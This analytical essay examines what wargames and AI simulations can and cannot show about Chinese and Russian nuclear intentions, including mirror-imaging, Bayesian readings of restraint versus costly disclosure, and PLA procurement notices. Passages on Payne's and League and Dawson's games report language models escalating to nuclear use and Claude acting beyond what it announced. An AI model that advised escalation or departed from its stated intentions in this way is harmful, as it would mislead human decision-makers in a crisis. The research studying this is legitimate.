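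A failure mode that two countries share may be more dangerous in one of them. *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems* (Saalman, 2026) cites research suggesting that Chinese launch orders would most likely go straight from the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces, to the launch units. Because fewer headquarters would handle an order, faulty software would have fewer chances to distort it, but fewer people could question it.

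Capability is easier to study than intention because some of it is public, while public sources can't show for certain what China's leaders would decide. Anyone can download an open Chinese model and test it, which shows the minimum capability available to the Chinese military. But game designers don't always use what is public. ICAS, a research institute in Washington, complains that two wargame projects on Taiwan never mentioned China's electronic warfare, although public reports describe a decade of Chinese training in it.

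### Goals chosen in advance

In many games, the designer decides what the adversary wants before anybody plays. Heath (2023), in *Wargames Can't Tell Us How to Deter a Chinese Attack on Taiwan*, observes that wargames about Taiwan usually assume that China is committed to invading and will accept any losses to succeed. This assumption does little harm when a game is used to estimate how many ships each side would lose, because that depends mainly on the forces involved. Whether China would start or escalate the war depends on much more, including its economy, its domestic politics and its view of American aims.

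Heath also criticises designers who add a sudden crisis to today's world. All the reasons China and the United States are at peace still apply in that world, so the players face the wrong incentives. Heath would instead base scenarios on the history of wars between great powers. That is sensible for war in general but helps less with AI, because no past nuclear crisis shows how leaders treat advice from a modern AI model.

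Some designers avoid the question of intention. In a study republished by The Republic of Agora (2024), experts played 15 rounds of a war game about a US-Chinese war in 2028, varying China's nuclear posture and whether strikes on the Chinese mainland were allowed. The study examined the military considerations behind nuclear use and explicitly did not estimate how likely it would be.

Language models don't remove the problem. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (2026), League and Dawson of Lawrence Livermore describe a game in which models led two nuclear-armed states with a border dispute. When the models set their own aims, the crisis ended without war, even after one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. When League and Dawson told that side to resolve the dispute on its own terms, the models used nuclear weapons. They ran each version only a few times, so the cause remains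 uncertain. If the stated aim was the cause, an analyst using such a game to predict China's behaviour would first need to know China's aim, which is much of what the game was supposed to reveal.

The same caution applies to results that look like forecasts. In the Heritage Foundation's baseline simulations with GPT-5.1, China won 32 per cent of the runs and 24 per cent ended in a negotiated settlement. These figures summarise one American model's output under the foundation's assumptions, so they are not the odds of a Chinese victory.

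On the other hand, League and Dawson make the good point that a state could predict its rival better if it knew which models the rival uses and for what. There is a little evidence of this about China. ETO's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* describes a March 2025 notice in which a Chinese military unit asked for a cyber training system that works with DeepSeek and other large models. An American analyst could describe a crisis to DeepSeek in Chinese and study its advice. The language could matter, since League and Dawson cite research showing that models answer more favorably about a government that tightly controls its country's press when prompted in that country's language.

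But the analyst would still not have enough information to make a prediction. The notice concerns cyber training, not nuclear command. The military may have retrained the model, or given it secret data and different instructions. DeepSeek launched in most runs of Touchent's test but very rarely chose nuclear use in the study by Jensen and colleagues, so an analyst who knew the model but not the prompt would have little basis for predicting what it would choose. Such tests are better at showing what bad advice a Chinese leader might receive than whether the leader would take it.

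### When Americans play the enemy

Mirror-imaging means assuming that an adversary reasons and decides as you would. It is hard to avoid when Americans play the Chinese or Russian side, even if they have studied the country for decades.

Millennium Challenge, an American military exercise in 2002, shows both the problem and a way to reduce it. The Hill recounts that the organisers hoped to prove a concept for networked warfare. They gave Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general, the resources of a Persian Gulf state such as Iran or Iraq and set him against a force with an aircraft carrier. When the American side disabled his electronic communications, he sent orders by motorcycle messenger and by flashing lights from mosque towers. His forces sank much of the fleet in the simulation. The organisers then restored the ships and restricted what he could do.

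A year later, the United States easily defeated Iraq's army and then spent eight years fighting insurgents for whom it had not planned. "Blue did not think like Red," the magazine Washingtonian wrote, using the usual names for one's own side and the enemy. The exercise could have helped by showing that an opponent need not fight in the way American planners found natural. However, it did not predict Iraq's behaviour, since Saddam Hussein's army never managed anything like Van Riper's attack and the insurgents fought in yet another way. Van Riper mainly discovered a weakness on the American side that any inventive opponent could have exploited.

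Differences among the players can matter as much as differences between countries. In the 1950s, mathematicians and social scientists at RAND, an American research institute, ran separate Cold War games. *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (2021) reports that the mathematicians were quick to launch nuclear weapons while the social scientists held back, and attributes the difference to the greater realism of the social scientists' game. Since two groups of colleagues can reach opposite results, a single group playing China is poor evidence of how China would act.

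Inviting Chinese players would help but not solve the whole problem. *Wargame players don't know that they don't know* (Downes-Martin, 2009) cites research showing that people cannot reliably predict their own decisions. A Chinese official could therefore be wrong about how Beijing would respond to a warning, even when answering in good faith.

Models also make this mistake. In one of Payne's games, Claude repeatedly went further than it had announced, and GPT-5.2 interpreted this as poor self-control. Claude's written reasoning presented it as deliberate. Payne calls the error projection, because GPT-5.2 itself tended to value consistency. An AI assistant that helps a human team think like the enemy could therefore add its own mirror-imaging to the team's.

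### How much realism is enough

*Wargaming for International Relations research* (Lin-Greenberg, Pauly and Schneider, 2022) gives the best general defence of wargames as evidence. It argues that wargames have more ecological validity than surveys, meaning that people behave more as they would in the real world. Players are more involved than survey respondents, have to deal with one another, and face the consequences of their earlier choices. Experienced players also resemble real decision-makers more closely than the public does.

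Lin-Greenberg and colleagues advise designers to aim for realism rather than prediction, and they acknowledge how hard it is to represent an adversary's thinking. Tecott (2022), in *Article Review 157*, thinks this advice understates what the method can do, because a game that shows why people act as they do should also improve predictions, at least probabilistic ones. Running a well-designed game many times could show how much one factor is likely to affect another.

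Tecott is right about causes, but that doesn't help much in judging how a particular government would act. The wargame by Schneider and colleagues makes it more plausible that an apparently reliable cyberattack would also tempt Chinese leaders, but they might not use one as often as the players did. Tecott also warns that a game can be more realistic than a survey but still not realistic enough, because its players don't face the destruction of cities and the deaths of millions.

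Pauly (2018), *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?*, is the strongest counterexample to the claim that games reveal little about intention. It examines declassified records of Cold War games played by senior US officials. The players held back from nuclear attacks partly because they feared retaliation, but also because they worried about their reputations or thought conventional weapons would work better. A Chinese analyst could learn something about American thinking from these records, since the players were close to the people who would have decided whether to use nuclear weapons.

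The match with history gives only modest support, though. Ludvik (2019) notes in *Article Review 120* that the historical answer to Pauly's question has been an almost unqualified no. Most theories of nuclear restraint would have predicted that answer, so the match can't confirm the particular reasons the players gave. American analysts also lack a comparable set of Chinese or Russian games with senior officials.

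Even senior players feel little of the pressure of a real crisis. Anderson (2022), in *The Value of Nuclear Crisis Simulations*, cites Robert Kennedy's account of the Cuban missile crisis, in which the strain overwhelmed some experienced men and brought out unexpected strengths in others. Anderson still recommends simulations because they let civilian leaders feel at least a little of that pressure. Pauly and Rose McDermott argue that nuclear crises depend heavily on the character and state of mind of individual leaders (RJISSF, *Policy Roundtable II-5*, 2023). According to AI Frontiers, only the chairman of China's Central Military Commission has the authority to order a nuclear launch. A professor or colonel who plays him in an exercise cannot show how he would react in a real crisis.

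Payne's games illustrate how behaviour at low stakes can mislead. When little was at risk, Claude did what it had announced 84 per cent of the time. At higher levels of escalation, it went further than announced in 60 to 70 per cent of its moves. Claude was also misled, in a game with a 12-turn deadline. On turn 11, when it was close to victory, it took GPT-5.2's failure to carry out a nuclear threat as a sign of weakening resolve. GPT-5.2 then threatened a strategic nuclear strike and won. The players were only language models, but a human observer could make the same mistake about a state that behaved well in an exercise.

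### Cheap restraint and costly disclosure

A simple calculation shows how little good behaviour in an exercise reveals. Suppose that an observer thinks a rival is equally likely to be cautious or reckless about AI in its nuclear command. A cautious state shows restraint in an exercise 95 per cent of the time. A reckless state does so 85 per cent of the time, because it knows that others are watching. These figures are invented. If the observer sees restraint, the probability that the rival is cautious becomes

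(0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.85) ≈ 0.53

The observer has learned almost nothing, because both kinds of state usually behave this way. Now suppose that the rival makes a disclosure that is costly to it, and that 60 per cent of cautious states but only 10 per cent of reckless ones would do this. The probability becomes

(0.5 × 0.60) / (0.5 × 0.60 + 0.5 × 0.10) ≈ 0.86

The next table adds the cases in which the observer sees the opposite, and an observer who starts out more suspicious.

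| What the observer sees | Belief that the rival is cautious, starting from 50% | Starting from 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Restraint in an exercise | 53% | 22% |
| No restraint in an exercise | 25% | 8% |
| A costly disclosure | 86% | 60% |
| No disclosure | 31% | 10% |

With these figures, it would take about 16 independent exercises in which a state showed restraint to provide as much evidence as one disclosure. The exercises would not be independent, however, because a state that pretends once will probably pretend again. Reckless behaviour in an exercise is more informative than restraint because it is rarer and because a state has little reason to fake it unless it wants to frighten its opponents.

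A disclosure distinguishes a reckless state from a careful one only if it would harm the reckless state more. Both kinds of state would spend the same amount on a conference. Letting foreign officers watch how warning crews use their software would be more damaging for a reckless state, because the officers might see that nobody checks the output. Gorbachev took a similar risk in 1989 when he let Americans measure a warhead on a Soviet cruiser over the objections of a leading weapon designer. Cochran predicted that Moscow would match an American withdrawal of such weapons from ships, and it did so in the autumn of 1991. This is one of the few cases in which joint work seems to have correctly indicated an adversary's intention, though the politics had changed by then and the detectors had little to do with the outcome.

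Silence is harder to interpret. Even a cautious Chinese government might refuse to disclose much, because ambiguity helps to protect its smaller arsenal. Suppose that only 15 per cent of cautious states in China's position would make the disclosure, against 10 per cent of reckless ones. A refusal would then lower an observer's belief that China is cautious from 50 per cent to only 49. An American official who used the earlier figures would lower it to 31 and wrongly conclude that China had revealed something important. Russia may also have withheld data from the joint warning centre in Colorado to hide the decay of its system rather than a reckless plan.

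All these probabilities can also change once states know how others will interpret their actions. If a disclosure reliably earns trust, a reckless government has more reason to stage one.

### What China's purchasing records add

Public documents can show what a military is trying to buy, which no exercise has shown. For *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) collected more than 9,000 AI-related requests that China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) published in 2023 and 2024, and reviewed those that concern command, intelligence and targeting. The PLA asked for software to predict social unrest and political tension from news and social media, and to help commanders plan responses to major events. Many requests were for ways to detect American ships and submarines.

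The PLA wrote these notices to get companies to build things, so it had less reason to exaggerate than it would in a speech aimed at foreigners. But a request doesn't show that anyone delivered a working system. Most of the budgets were small and most of the deadlines short, often three to six months, which suggests the notices were for experiments. The collection also excludes classified documents, where requests related to nuclear command would most likely be. The notices are no longer online, so other researchers can't easily check them.

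The studies disagree about trust in AI. Probasco and colleagues report that the PLA sees decision-support software as a way to compensate for perceived weaknesses in its officers. *China and AI-Military Integration* (Yuan, 2026) finds that Chinese analysts have relatively little trust in AI and want humans to remain central, particularly in nuclear command. Both could be true, since the buyers mostly want software for conventional operations and the analysts are writing about nuclear risks. The analysts may also have little influence over what the PLA buys. The experiments on trust give another reason for caution, because what people said about AI did not reliably predict how often they followed its bad advice.

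Chinese opinion also varies. Saalman describes a 2018 Tsinghua University report arguing that better reconnaissance could give leaders more credible information when rivals distrust each other. An exercise with one or two Chinese experts might easily include only optimists or only worriers.

Saalman also compares official statements with technical, media and industry reports, and finds that those reports allow a more even comparison between countries. The United States has published by far the most official material on AI and nuclear weapons, with China a distant second. Technical sources suggest that China uses AI for situational awareness in its radars and early-warning platforms. But an article about a radar rarely shows how much officers rely on it, and Yuan notes that there is little public information about AI in China's nuclear forces.

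CNAS's *Averting AI Armageddon* (2025) argues that the risk of a given use of AI depends on the role of humans, whether the AI is a single point of failure, and whether AI favours attack or defence. Purchasing records help somewhat with the balance between attack and defence, because they show what the PLA hopes to find and strike. They reveal little about the role of humans or single points of failure, which matter more for a false alarm.

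If the PLA's software collects foreign news to assess a crisis, an American president's careless post could enter a Chinese assessment as data. Probasco and colleagues think the United States may have to rethink how it sends signals. A joint exercise could explore this by giving an open Chinese model and an open American one the same week of news reports and comparing their summaries.

### The thinner record on Russia

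Russia has published much less about AI in its nuclear forces, so outsiders depend mostly on what Russian experts write. CNAS expects talks with both Russia and China to be difficult, because both countries' relations with the United States have worsened and they have coordinated more closely with each other.

The most revealing Russian evidence is Perimetr, a Cold War system. If it could not establish a communications link, it would automatically pass launch authority to the lower-level official operating it, according to War on the Rocks. Soviet leaders spent money on the system and accepted its dangers, so it shows what they feared far more convincingly than a game could. But analysts could cite the automatic transfer of authority as evidence that Russia will automate its retaliation, or the official's role as evidence that it will keep a human in control. Perimetr also reflects the fears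 of leaders who are no longer in power.

### Vocabulary, worries and red lines

Even when exercises don't reveal what a rival would choose, a government can still learn a good deal from them, particularly about how the two sides use terms differently. In 2024 China agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, but its November 2025 white paper on arms control refers more generally to human control of "relevant weapon systems". Saalman treats this as a sign that China's position could change. Asking Chinese players in an exercise whether an early-warning radar counts as a relevant weapon system would be more useful than studying the phrase for another year.

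These exercises can also show what a rival worries about. Yuan reports that Chinese analysts fear American AI could find China's missile launchers and submarines, making a disarming attack possible. This agrees with the earlier European survey, so the fear is probably real and not just a message meant for one audience. American planners who think mainly about false alarms might otherwise overlook how threatening their surveillance tools look to China.

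Red lines are less reliable, because a state gains if its opponents believe it has many. Still, if every Chinese team treats the tracking of mobile missiles as preparation for an attack, American officers should take that seriously. Ignoring a real red line in a nuclear crisis could do enormous harm, while respecting a false one may only mean collecting less intelligence. But a rival that noticed its false red lines were being respected would have a reason to invent more.

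The most dependable benefit is that players can discover errors in their own assumptions. A US officer who often plays the enemy argues in CIMSEC's *Seven Reflections of a Red Commander* that wargames should be about what one's own side learns. Yuan finds that the major powers are pursuing AI for nuclear command on an assumption that badly needs this kind of test, namely that the others are doing the same. Yet Chinese experts broadly agree that there is no clear sign that nuclear-armed states intend to apply AI to the weapons themselves.

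Organisers could measure such errors directly. In Payne's games without deadlines, the models' average error in forecasting the opponent's next move ranged from 85 points for Claude to 149 for Gemini. Human teams could make sealed predictions before each round. The Americans, for example, would write down what they expected the Chinese team to do and, separately, what they would do in its place. If the two answers usually matched and the predictions were usually wrong, the Americans would have good evidence that they were mirror-imaging.
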